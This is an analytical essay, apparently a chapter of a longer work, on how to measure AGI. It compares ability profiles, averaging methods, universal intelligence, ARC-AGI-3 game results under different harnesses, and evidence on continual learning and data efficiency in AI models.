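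Burnell and colleagues' list differs from Hendrycks's in ways that affect which systems would pass. Speed is a tenth of Hendrycks's score, but Burnell and colleagues leave it out of their ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and the network, and they recommend measuring it separately. They include metacognition as a separate faculty, which Hendrycks doesn't. They leave out creativity because people can't agree on what makes a new idea good, and they also exclude propensities, such as a system's willingness to take risks.

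They propose to build a profile in three stages. Testers first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that no model has trained on them, and varied in format, with some that are easy for people. An independent party should check the tasks and the results. Then a large sample of adults, representative of the population with at least upper secondary education, does the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, the testers calculate what percentage of the sample the system beats on each faculty. They must also report how uncertain each figure is, since a model can do well on a task in one attempt and badly in the next.

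Burnell and colleagues describe three kinds of profile rather than adding the ten percentages together. A system below the human median on one or more faculties has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle with some real-world tasks. A system above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many settings. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample on every faculty, though Burnell and colleagues would want to examine it further before drawing conclusions.

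Very few people would be above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be (½ to the tenth power). People who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, but even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, the proportion would be only one in eleven. The other ten would have what Burnell and colleagues call significant cognitive weaknesses, though most of them hold down jobs and bring up children.

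A machine that passed the adult median on all ten faculties would be more than the peer of a typical adult, and one that narrowly missed a single median might still be a peer. A lower threshold, such as the level that 95% of adults reach on each faculty, would be more useful for finding out whether a machine has gaps that people don't have. People below that level usually need help with some part of ordinary life.

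The paper profiles only hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues thought that existing tests left large gaps, especially in learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, and Google DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests when it announced the framework. One of the winners of the executive functions prize describes designing a test for it in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. New tests supply part of the first stage. The second stage, collecting results from a large and representative sample of adults, is slower and more expensive. No profile of a real system seems to have appeared yet.

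### Can a strength make up for a weakness?

Hendrycks and colleagues add up their ten scores, so a machine gains as much from 5 more points in one domain as from 5 more in any other. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage instead proposed ten very varied tasks as a test of AGI. According to the AGI Society, they would count success at eight as strong evidence, even if the machine failed the other two completely, whereas DeepMind's second kind of profile allows no complete failures.

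Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, puts such choices on a single scale with the generalised mean. For *n* scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, it is

M(*p*) = ((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

The exponent *p* sets how far high scores can compensate for low ones. At *p* = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean, or ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores. At *p* = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, and as *p* falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest score. A system with scores of 100 and 25 gets 62.5 by the arithmetic mean, 50 by the geometric, 40 by the harmonic and 25 if only the lowest score counts.

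The choice between the arithmetic and geometric mean matters most when a score is zero. A system with nine scores of 100 and one of 0 has an arithmetic mean of 90, which would make it nearly a complete human mind. Because the geometric mean multiplies the scores together, it is 0, the same as for a system that scores 0 on everything.

Fourati avoids choosing a single value of *p* by calculating the mean for every *p* from −1 to 1 and averaging the results. This gives GPT-4 a score of 7% and GPT-5 a score of 24%, down from arithmetic means of 27% and 58%. The low figure is mostly due to the zero for storing memories. Fourati also imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on storing memories and the same as GPT-5 on everything else. The arithmetic mean would rise only from 58% to 61%, but the geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%.

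GPT-5's geometric mean should be 0, because one of its scores is 0. Fourati gets 16 by replacing every zero with one millionth of a perfect score, so that a single zero doesn't make the whole mean zero. The size of that replacement is arbitrary, but it greatly affects the result. For the system with nine perfect scores, a replacement of one millionth gives a geometric mean of 25%, while one hundredth gives 63%. No memory test is precise enough to distinguish a millionth of human ability from a hundredth, so the geometric mean of a profile with a zero in it is not very informative. The average over all values of *p* is less sensitive to the replacement, but it still depends on the range chosen, and nobody has a reason from psychology for stopping at −1.

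Fourati argues that 24% is nonetheless the more realistic figure, since it is close to GPT-5's score of 10% to 18% (depending on the version) on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles from ARC Prize. This is weak support, because there's no reason a true measure of general ability should equal the share of puzzles a model solves in one set. ARC-AGI-2 was also designed to be hard for the models of its time.

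Fourati's underlying complaint, that a high total can hide a serious weakness, is better founded, and Hendrycks and colleagues share it. They say that a system scoring 90% overall but zero for storing memories would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total. Whether a strength can make up for a weakness depends on what the abilities are for.

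Sometimes one ability can stand in for another. A visitor who wants to find the station can read a map, remember the way or ask someone. If each method works half the time, independently of the others, at least one will work seven times in eight, so a poor memory does little harm to somebody who reads maps well. Other work needs every ability at once. A nurse has to read the charts, notice a change in a patient's breathing, remember what the doctor said and explain it all to the next shift. If each of the four independently goes right 95% of the time, the whole shift goes right about 81% of the time. If the nurse's memory works only 10% of the time, that falls to about 9%, and even perfect chart reading can't raise it above 10%. An average of the abilities therefore suits the visitor's problem fairly well, but the nurse's calls for something closer to the strictest rule.

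Current AI systems rely heavily on substitution, which Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions". Developers put an entire codebase or a long record of earlier work into the text a model reads before it answers, so that the model doesn't have to remember it. They also connect models to search engines so that facts don't have to come from the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues say these workarounds disguise a weakness, and that rereading is inefficient and fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context.

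They are too quick to dismiss workarounds as shams. People keep diaries and look things up, and an accountant who checks the tax tables is no worse for it. A substitute should be judged by whether it works in the cases where people would use the original ability, including the difficult ones. A model with good notes may be able to recall an address from that morning, which would have earned GPT-5 a point if its notes had worked, but it may not be able to learn a skill that nobody can put into words. Researchers can test this by giving a system tasks that call for the missing ability and letting it use any substitute. There is now a good deal of evidence about how well notes replace lasting memory.

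For now, a single percentage for progress towards AGI conveys very little. GPT-5 scores 58%, 39%, 24% or 0% depending on how its results are weighted and averaged, and nobody can settle which method is right by looking at GPT-5. The individual scores behind these percentages are much more useful, because a hospital or a software company can see which of the low ones would affect its own work.

### A measure without people in it

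All these proposals use people as the yardstick. Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, who had supervised his doctorate, tried to do without one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They collected dozens of definitions of intelligence and boiled them down to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then turned that into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

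The agent, π, could be a person, a program or a dog. An environment, μ, is anything that takes the agent's actions one by one and returns an observation and a reward each time, as a video game returns a new picture and some points. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it measures success. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, which measures how complex it is. Υ, the agent's universal intelligence, is the weighted sum of its success in every environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

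Suppose, unrealistically, that there were only two environments, with shortest programs of 3 and 5 bits. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that scored 0.9 in the simple environment and 0 in the complex one would have an intelligence of 0.1125. An agent that scored 0.5 in the simple one and 1 in the complex one would have an intelligence of about 0.094, so it would count as less intelligent even though it coped with both. Because the formula is a weighted sum, strengths can compensate for weaknesses, as they can in an average.

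Simple environments get more weight because Legg and Hutter wanted to reward agents for assuming, as scientists do, that simpler explanations are more likely. The set contains environments of every level of complexity, so an agent can't score well by mastering a few. A chess program, for example, would score almost nothing outside chess.

Nobody can calculate Υ for any agent of interest, and faster computers won't help. The sum has infinitely many terms, and there is no general way of finding K. Suppose a program could find the length of the shortest program that prints any given output. One could use it to write a second program that goes through all possible outputs in order and prints the first one whose shortest program is more than a million bits long. The second program would need only a few thousand bits, which contradicts the fact that its output can't be printed by any program of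 a million bits or fewer, so the first program can't exist. The same result follows from Turing's proof, described in the second section, that some precise problems have no general method of solution.

The measure also depends partly on an arbitrary choice, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a contrived enough language can give a foolish agent a high score, because the few environments that suit the agent can be made to have the shortest programs.

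Researchers can still approximate the idea by testing agents on a sample of randomly generated environments. The AGI Society's list of proposals includes one such test, which José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe designed to suit agents of any speed and any level of ability. The formula is also useful as an ideal to compare practical tests with, even though nobody can compute it. It shows, for example, that a score on 20 games is evidence of general ability only if the games are a fair sample of a much larger set. But an approximate Υ would not settle whether a machine is a person's equal, because most of the environments would be nothing like human life and people might do badly in them.

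### Are people general themselves?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that it is a mistake to treat human intelligence as the model of generality. They argue that evolution made people very good at what mattered for survival, such as moving about and understanding what they see, and that people call this general because they don't notice what they can't do.

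Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player ever. A computer scientist can now easily write a program that beats him. They argue that Carlsen is therefore good at chess only by human standards, and that humans are bad at chess. If a lifetime of work by the most gifted person alive produces a mediocre result compared with what is possible, the human ability to learn "anything" must have limits.

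Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, much as any computer can run any program.

Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough time or memory. Simple arithmetic supports this. A panel of 30 switches has about a billion settings, and a rule could fix whether a lamp is on for each one. A few such rules are easy to learn, such as "the lamp is on when switch 7 is up". Nearly all the others have no pattern, so the only way to know one is to memorize about a billion separate answers. An 80-year life has about 2.5 billion seconds, so people could learn only a vanishingly small fraction of the possible rules.

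This seems right, but it is an argument about the word "general". No machine can learn most of those rules efficiently either, because they have no pattern to learn. Goldfeder and colleagues accept this, and for that reason reject definitions of AGI that cover everything computable. They also reject definitions that cover only what people can do, including Hendrycks's, because it is inconsistent to call a limited range general. Dropping the "G" from "AGI" could answer the second objection. A machine that could do everything on a complete list of human abilities would be people's equal across that range, whether or not the range deserves to be called general, and even if both were bad at memorizing switch settings.

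Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the objection that this is only semantics, and reply that the name of a field's goal affects what people try to build. That is a fair point about research, since a field that aims to copy people may neglect useful things that people can't do. They propose a different goal, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning a system that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and can also fill in where people have no ability. But somebody has to decide what is important, and Rebecca Johnson's objection to OpenAI's "economically valuable work" applies here too. The proposal's emphasis on learning is more valuable. A list of things a system can already do never ends, they point out, but one can measure how quickly it gets good at something new.

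### Minimal AGI

Legg contributed to most of these proposals. In June 2026 he, Hutter and other researchers at Google DeepMind published *From AGI to ASI*, which treats AGI as the first of three stages, below artificial superintelligence and universal AI, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026). Legg also uses a weaker notion, "minimal AGI", for an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. He contrasts it with "full AGI", which would also cover what only exceptional people achieve, such as devising a new theory in physics.

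The word "typically" avoids the problem with medians because it requires a minimal AGI to manage the things most people can do, but not to be above average at everything. This is the hardest requirement for a machine with uneven abilities to meet, and proving the Navier–Stokes result would not help it do so.

In a Google DeepMind podcast in December 2025, Legg suggested a two-step test. A system would first take a large set of tasks on which researchers know how people normally perform. If it passed, a team would spend a month or two looking for any cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't. If they found one, the system would not be a minimal AGI. The second step lets the team test abilities missing from any fixed list, including lists that come from psychology. It also gives sceptics such as Toby Walsh, who expects Astra to fail at things an eight-year-old can do,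 a fair way to prove their point. In borderline cases, it will be hard to agree on whether a task is cognitive and whether people can typically do it.

For more than a decade Legg, who suggested the term AGI, gave roughly even odds of AGI by 2028. On 25 November 2026 he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65% (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, 2026). This is his judgment rather than a test result, and he works for a company that is trying to build AGI. But it implies that he did not think Astra or any other system had clearly reached even the minimal version, nearly three months after Brockman and Huang announced that AGI had arrived.

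## Do machines learn new things as well as people do?

Even a complete list of abilities describes only what a system can do when it is tested. People who can't yet drive or read a balance sheet can usually learn to, and a machine that couldn't learn would fall behind them as soon as the work changed. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google and later a co-founder of ARC Prize, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence lies in this ability to learn and not in any skill it produces.

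### How developers can buy skill

Chollet starts from the premise that developers can give a program as much skill as they like at any one task, either by writing their own knowledge into it, as IBM's engineers did with Deep Blue, or by giving it more training data. He imagines a program that stores every video game situation from its practice data with a good response. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and copies the response. With unlimited practice data, this program could master any video game, but it could hardly handle anything unlike its data.

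A test of skill can't distinguish a system that learns well from one that was given a lot of knowledge or practice. Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much new skill a system gains, over some range of tasks, from what it already knows and the practice it gets.

The scope is the range of tasks. It has to be stated because performance can differ even between closely related tasks. People, for example, are good at finding the shortest route through a few towns but bad at finding the longest. Priors are what the system knows before it starts, and experience is the information it gains from practice. Generalisation difficulty is how far the final test goes beyond the practice. For learner drivers who practise on dry roads, it is low if the test is on a dry road and high if the test is in snow.

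In simplified form, each task adds this much to a system's intelligence, and Chollet averages the result over the whole scope:

value of the task × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

The last three quantities are fractions of the information in the shortest program that does the task well enough. Suppose two systems learn a card game with a value of 1 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.1. If one needs experience of 0.2 and the other 0.5, the first scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.2) = 2 and the second 0.6/(0.1 + 0.5) = 1, though both would get the same mark in an exam afterwards. Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system, for the same reason that nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, but the formula shows what a good test has to control for.

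The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all we ordinarily mean by the word. That seems right, since a retired judge may take longer than a ten-year-old to learn a new phone without being less intelligent overall. Chollet didn't claim that his definition was the only correct one either. But a machine that learned much less efficiently than people would still lack something they have, whether or not we call it intelligence.

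### Games without instructions

Chollet published a set of puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI-1, along with his definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The puzzles rely only on knowledge that many psychologists think is innate, such as that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, and the basics of number and geometry.

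Companies can make models better at such puzzles too, by generating millions of similar ones and training on them. ARC Prize believes this happened, intentionally or not, with ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt gave only numbers and didn't mention ARC, yet the model's reasoning correctly matched the numbers to the puzzles' colours.

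In March 2026 ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small games described in the technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or what counts as winning. The prompt for AI models begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." In one game, the player has to discover that a bucket can turn, and that turning it the right way before dipping it in paint reproduces a pattern in the corner. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Each game's first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far.

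ARC Prize published 25 of the games. It kept the other 110 private and gave them mostly different mechanics so that developers couldn't prepare for them. It uses 55 of the private games to score commercial models.

To see how people did, ARC Prize paid members of the public to come to a testing centre in San Francisco for 90 minutes. The technical report gives the number of participants as 486, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives 458. About ten people tried each game once, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them finished.

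The score depends on how many actions a player needs, so a system can't do well by trying everything. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by the number of actions they took and uses the upper median as its baseline, *h*. If four people took 20, 26, 34 and 50 actions, the baseline is 34. An AI that completes the level in *a* actions scores

(*h* / *a*)², up to a maximum of 115%

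In this example, the model would score 100% for taking 34 actions, 25% for 68 and 1% for 340. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the model can think for any length of time between them.

Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. A system that completed the first four levels at the human baseline and failed the fifth would score 10/15, or 67%. If it took twice as many actions on each of those four levels, it would score 17%.

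Until 14 April, the baseline was the second-best player. ARC Prize changed it because one person's lucky early choice could set the standard for a level, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). The change raised scores by only about half a percentage point. ARC Prize's analysis of Astra's play described the human baseline simply as the median, which would be 30 rather than 34 in the example. Both figures exclude players who never completed the level.

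ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the games, but this means only that at least two people finished each one. Across the 25 public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. After reading the technical report, momom2, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, called the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", a term for choosing an analysis that gives the desired result. The criticism of the 100% figure is fair because most attempts failed, but the gap at launch was still very large. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones.

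### From under 1% to 100%

The best model at launch, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 recordings of two slightly later models, which did no better, and found three common kinds of failure.

The most common failure was that a model noticed what an action did but didn't work out what it was for. In the paint game, Opus 4.7 had seen by its fourth action that one key turned the bucket, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped the paint, but it never combined the two. Models also mistook the games for ones they knew from training, such as Tetris, Frogger or Pong, and wasted actions on rules that didn't apply. They could also win a level without understanding the game. In another game, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required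 pushing things and matching shapes, but the model kept its theory and never recovered.

Part of the trouble may have come from the harness, the software that ran the model through the test, rather than from the model's ability to learn. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which puzzled its developers because the model had beaten commercial video games. They found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and kept only its moves and some brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest part of this record once it passed 175,000 characters. Each picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so the record held about 40 pictures at most.

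OpenAI then let the model keep its reasoning and had it summarise old material instead of losing it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepted such settings as fair as long as they weren't developed for the test, all customers could use them, and companies reported them along with the cost. ARC Prize has good reason for the first condition, because in early tests a harness designed around a few of the public games raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

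In September, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra with its standard harness and with OpenAI's adapter. The standard harness carries forward notes the model writes, while the adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning and summarises long histories.

| Date (2026) | Model | Score on private games | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Standard |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
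| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | OpenAI's adapter |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | Not stated |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% | Not stated |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% | Not stated |

The November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which has no scores after 20 November. It doesn't list the harness, but its figure for GPT-6 matches the run with OpenAI's adapter, so the other top scores probably also come from the companies' own adapters. Not every recent model can play the games well. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in October but only 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3.

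TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% mixes the two harnesses. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement in two months.

The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, but the adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because people remember what they were thinking one move ago without writing it down. The choice hardly affects the comparison with an average person. If the average tester would score about 48% on the easier public games, Astra's 62.7% on the private ones was already higher.

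### Fewer actions than people

With the adapter and the highest reasoning setting, Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected the number of actions to keep separating people from machines, because even an AI that eventually solved a game would need much more exploration than a person. It now thinks success is closer to all or nothing, because once the leading models understand how a game works, they generally play it about as efficiently as people do.

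Astra also did not depend on long deliberation between moves. It still scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning setting turned off. In the standard harness, it invented a shorthand to record where objects were, what each control did, and the moves it planned to make, in order. Opus 4.7 had failed to turn its observations into a plan like this, so Astra's results look like a real improvement in learning from a few observations.

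Astra costs far more per game than human testers do. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. Testers cost ARC Prize about $13 a game before bonuses. Most of that paid for their time, so ARC Prize also estimated the energy their brains used. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so a 90-minute session takes 0.03 kilowatt-hours. At $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, that costs 0.6 cents, or less than a tenth of a cent per game. The price of using Astra covers chips, buildings and profit as well as electricity, so comparing it with the cost of a brain's energy exaggerates the difference in energy use.

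The comparison also depends on prior knowledge. Astra had trained on vastly more text than any tester had read, and ARC Prize can't rule out that a company has trained a model on similar games. In 2019 Chollet wrote that a test based on innate human knowledge should not be used for AI systems with more extensive prior knowledge, and every large language model has such knowledge. The private games are unusual enough that knowledge alone wouldn't solve them, so the result shows that Astra can learn a small, unfamiliar game from very little experience of it, but not that it could do so starting with only a tester's knowledge.

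ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it kept that position in September. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet." The games are small, their rules never change, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and each has a definite way to win. Someone learning to manage a shop or raise a child has to cope with rules that change and goals that nobody has fully defined. They also have much longer to learn than the few minutes a game takes, and have to remember what they learned.

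### Learning that lasts

A tester who came back a month later would probably remember how the bucket worked. Astra would have to work it out again, unless the harness had saved its notes. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark that more than 50 professionals helped to write, describes a system's knowledge as having two parts. One is its weights, θ, and the other is everything the harness keeps outside the weights, *s*. Experience could in principle change both:

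(θ, *s*) → (θ′, *s*′)

In most current agents θ stays the same once training ends, and only *s* changes.

Developers could keep training a model while people use it, but new training tends to damage old skills. Researchers showed this in 1989 and call it catastrophic forgetting. It can happen even in a network with two weights that multiplies each by an input and adds the results. Suppose both weights are 1, so inputs of 1 and 1 correctly give 2. If the network is then trained to give 3 for inputs of 1 and 0, the second weight has no effect on the answer, so training changes only the first, which rises to 3. The network can now do the new task, but inputs of 1 and 1 give 4 instead of 2. Weights of 3 and −1 would do both tasks, but training on the new task alone leaves the second weight at 1.

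Researchers can reduce this forgetting, for example by mixing old examples into the new training. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of training by reward, thinks forgetting is "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, so he has a commercial interest in the claim. The company's agents will test whether he is right.

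Language models learn new things mainly from the text in their current input, which researchers call in-context learning. If a user explains a new expenses policy and gives two examples, a good model can apply it immediately. Models used the same ability to learn ARC Prize's games. But a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and it loses what it learned from that text once the text is gone, unless the surrounding software saves it as notes, past cases or written procedures.

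*Continual Learning Exam* tests how well this works in 120 sequences of five office assignments, covering 89 occupations. Later assignments draw on details from earlier ones, such as a client's preferences or a way of using some software, and an agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next. With feedback and a second try after a failure, the best of 17 systems, Anthropic's Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished all five in 23.3% of the sequences. The feedback and second try raised the pass rate by a median of 5.3 percentage points across the 17 systems.

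The overall pass rate can't show whether Opus 5 learned from the earlier assignments. A system that learned nothing and had a 75% chance of passing each assignment would finish all five 24% of the time (0.75⁵). Because a failure ends the sequence, it would pass only 46% of all the assignments. Opus 5's results were almost the same. It may still have learned a good deal, if the later assignments would have been much harder without experience of the earlier ones.

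To measure learning, researchers have to compare an agent that keeps its experience with an identical one that doesn't. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) allows this comparison in six fields, including software engineering and forecasting disease outbreaks. Its tasks share a hidden structure, such as an opponent's strategy, that only an agent with memory can discover over time. The paper concludes that AI needs better systems for continual learning.

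*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on machine-learning research problems. One copy of each agent worked through a series of related problems, keeping its history and files, while another started fresh on each one. Both copies usually had 30 minutes per problem and could submit several solutions before choosing one.

The main measure averages an agent's best score so far over the whole 30 minutes, so finding good solutions early raises the result. An agent that scores nothing for 6 minutes, then reaches 80 points and never improves, would get 64. If it took 15 minutes to reach 80, it would get 40. By this measure, all five agents benefited from experience, with gains ranging from 3.0 points for GPT-5.4 to 21.3 for Kimi K3.

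But the gains mostly disappeared by the deadline. The agents with experience led by an average of 24 points a quarter of the way through, but by 1.2 at the end, when only two of the five were still ahead. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol chose slightly worse final solutions on average with experience than without it. In another experiment, Qin and colleagues gave agents relevant lessons from earlier problems, lessons from the wrong problems, or no lessons. The relevant lessons changed how the agents started and searched, but didn't consistently improve their final results.

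Most of the comparisons used only one pair of runs, and half an hour is short for a research problem. Still, the results fit the broader complaint in *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) that agents repeat mistakes, struggle with outdated information, and can't reliably improve over long periods of use. People also repeat mistakes, but we expect an employee to do better work after a year, not just to start faster.

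The choice between written notes and changed weights would be a detail, as Greg Brockman believes, if notes worked as well as changed weights. So far, notes seem to work best for things that someone can write down, such as an address, a client's preference or the cause of last week's crash. A surgeon's feel for tissue or an editor's ear for a bad sentence comes from practice and is hard to put into a note. But the experiments on lasting learning used models released before Astra. Astra takes good notes within a game, and it may also make better use of notes between jobs than those models did.

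### How much a child hears and a model reads

Training can put a skill into a model's weights, but models need far more data than people do. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, compares the amounts. Someone who hears or reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million by adulthood. The leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of words and word fragments, roughly 50,000 to a million times as much.

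Children also see, touch and move. Counting what they take in through their senses would, by the essay's estimate, raise their total to tens or hundreds of billions of word-sized pieces and shrink the gap to perhaps a thousandfold. The essay replies that people who are born blind or deaf have the same general intelligence as anyone else. This shows that neither sight nor hearing is essential, but not that the senses together contribute little, since a blind child still explores by touch and sound.

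The essay estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a teenager learning to drive. This estimate counts the teenager's 16 years of learning how things move as training, because it would be unfair to count only the 20 hours of driving lessons.

Another possible explanation is that models are still too small. Larger models learn more from the same data, and the brain has about 100 trillion synapses, compared with perhaps 5 trillion weights in a leading model. Researchers at DeepMind fitted a formula in 2022 for a language model's error after training:

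error = E + A / *N*^0.34 + B / *D*^0.28

*N* is the number of weights, *D* is the amount of data, and E, A and B are constants. When developers divide their computing power optimally between model size and data, the two fractions are similar. An infinitely large model would make the first fraction zero. The second could then grow to about 1.8 times its value without increasing the total error, which would cut the data needed by a factor of about 8.5. The essay rounds this to ten and concludes that increasing model size can't close a gap of thousands of times or more. That is convincing for models trained in the same way, but the formula doesn't cover other ways of learning.

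### Did evolution do the child's homework?

Perhaps the comparison should include evolution. On this view, hundreds of millions of years of evolution were the human equivalent of a model's training, and a child's few years of experience only refine the result.

Evolution couldn't have stored that much knowledge in our genes. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes. A model with 5 trillion weights takes up several terabytes, thousands of times as much. Chollet adds that evolution can only record things that affect survival and stay the same for a very long time. He thinks most innate human knowledge is ancient and shared with other primates, so it can't include much about contracts or calculus.

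A small amount of the right knowledge can save a great deal of practice. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues gave people a simple video game, then disguised its objects so that players could no longer recognize ladders or dangers by sight. People took over 20 minutes to finish the disguised game, compared with under 2 for the original. Much of what looked like fast learning in the original game was knowledge they already had. Some of that knowledge, such as what a ladder is for, came from their own lives and not from evolution.

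Chollet distinguishes two things that evolution may have given us. One is knowledge about the world, such as that objects don't vanish, and he thinks a fair test should give the machine the same knowledge. The other is a good way of learning, such as a tendency to look for causes. He wouldn't correct for that, because he considers it part of intelligence. If evolution mainly gave children a better way to learn, that would explain why they need so little data, but they would still be better learners than machines.

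Evolution also doesn't explain why models still need so much data after reading most of the internet. The essay says companies hire hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for a single skill, such as turning old documents into tidy Word files. During training, a model may attempt each practice problem hundreds or thousands of times. An educated adult can learn a new programming language with far fewer teachers.

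Astra's success at ARC Prize's games doesn't contradict this, because it involved a different process. Within a context, the best models can now learn small, rule-based things at least as quickly as people, but they don't keep what they learn. Training produces lasting skills, but slowly and at great expense. People can get better at something within a week and still be better at it a year later.

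### Does it matter how long learning took?

Chen and colleagues reply that a chess player who took much longer than others to become a master is no less of a master. As Erika Johnson describes their paper, they try to separate what intelligence requires from what people happen to have because of how they evolved. They put learning from few examples in the second group.

How much practice a system needed to learn chess doesn't matter afterwards, because chess doesn't change. Likewise, a hospital that wants a system to read one kind of scan has no reason to care how many scans the system trained on. But a slow learner is at a disadvantage again with every new skill. Suppose two players have reached the same standard, one in 2,000 games and the other in 2 million, and the rules then change so that both must relearn a tenth of what they know. At the same rates, the first needs 200 games to recover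 and the second needs 200,000.

However, a machine's slow learning costs less than a person's would. The essay on data gives the example of someone who had to read every public repository on the code-sharing site GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would pay for that education, because the graduate could work on only one project at a time. But a company can train a model once and run any number of copies. If training costs 100,000 times as much as a person's education and a million copies use the result, each copy's share is a tenth of the cost of the person's education.

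This works for skills that many customers want and that developers know about in advance. It works less well for the habits of one small firm, or for a problem that has only just appeared, because there may be nothing to train on and nobody to share the cost with. In those cases the system has to rely on its context and notes. According to the essay, AI companies plan to solve this by first automating AI research, then having the automated researchers find a way to learn from less data. The recent proofs in mathematics make that plan more plausible, since they show that slow learners can solve problems that no person had solved. But a proof can be checked as soon as it is written, while it could take months to find out whether a new kind of learner keeps improving on the job.

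## Why do machines that prove theorems fail at things people find easy?

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's language model. That month, researchers at Google published a test of easy questions on which models from several companies miscounted coffee mugs in a picture. Researchers call this mix of abilities "jagged", meaning far above human level at some tasks and below it at others.

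### Two famous problems

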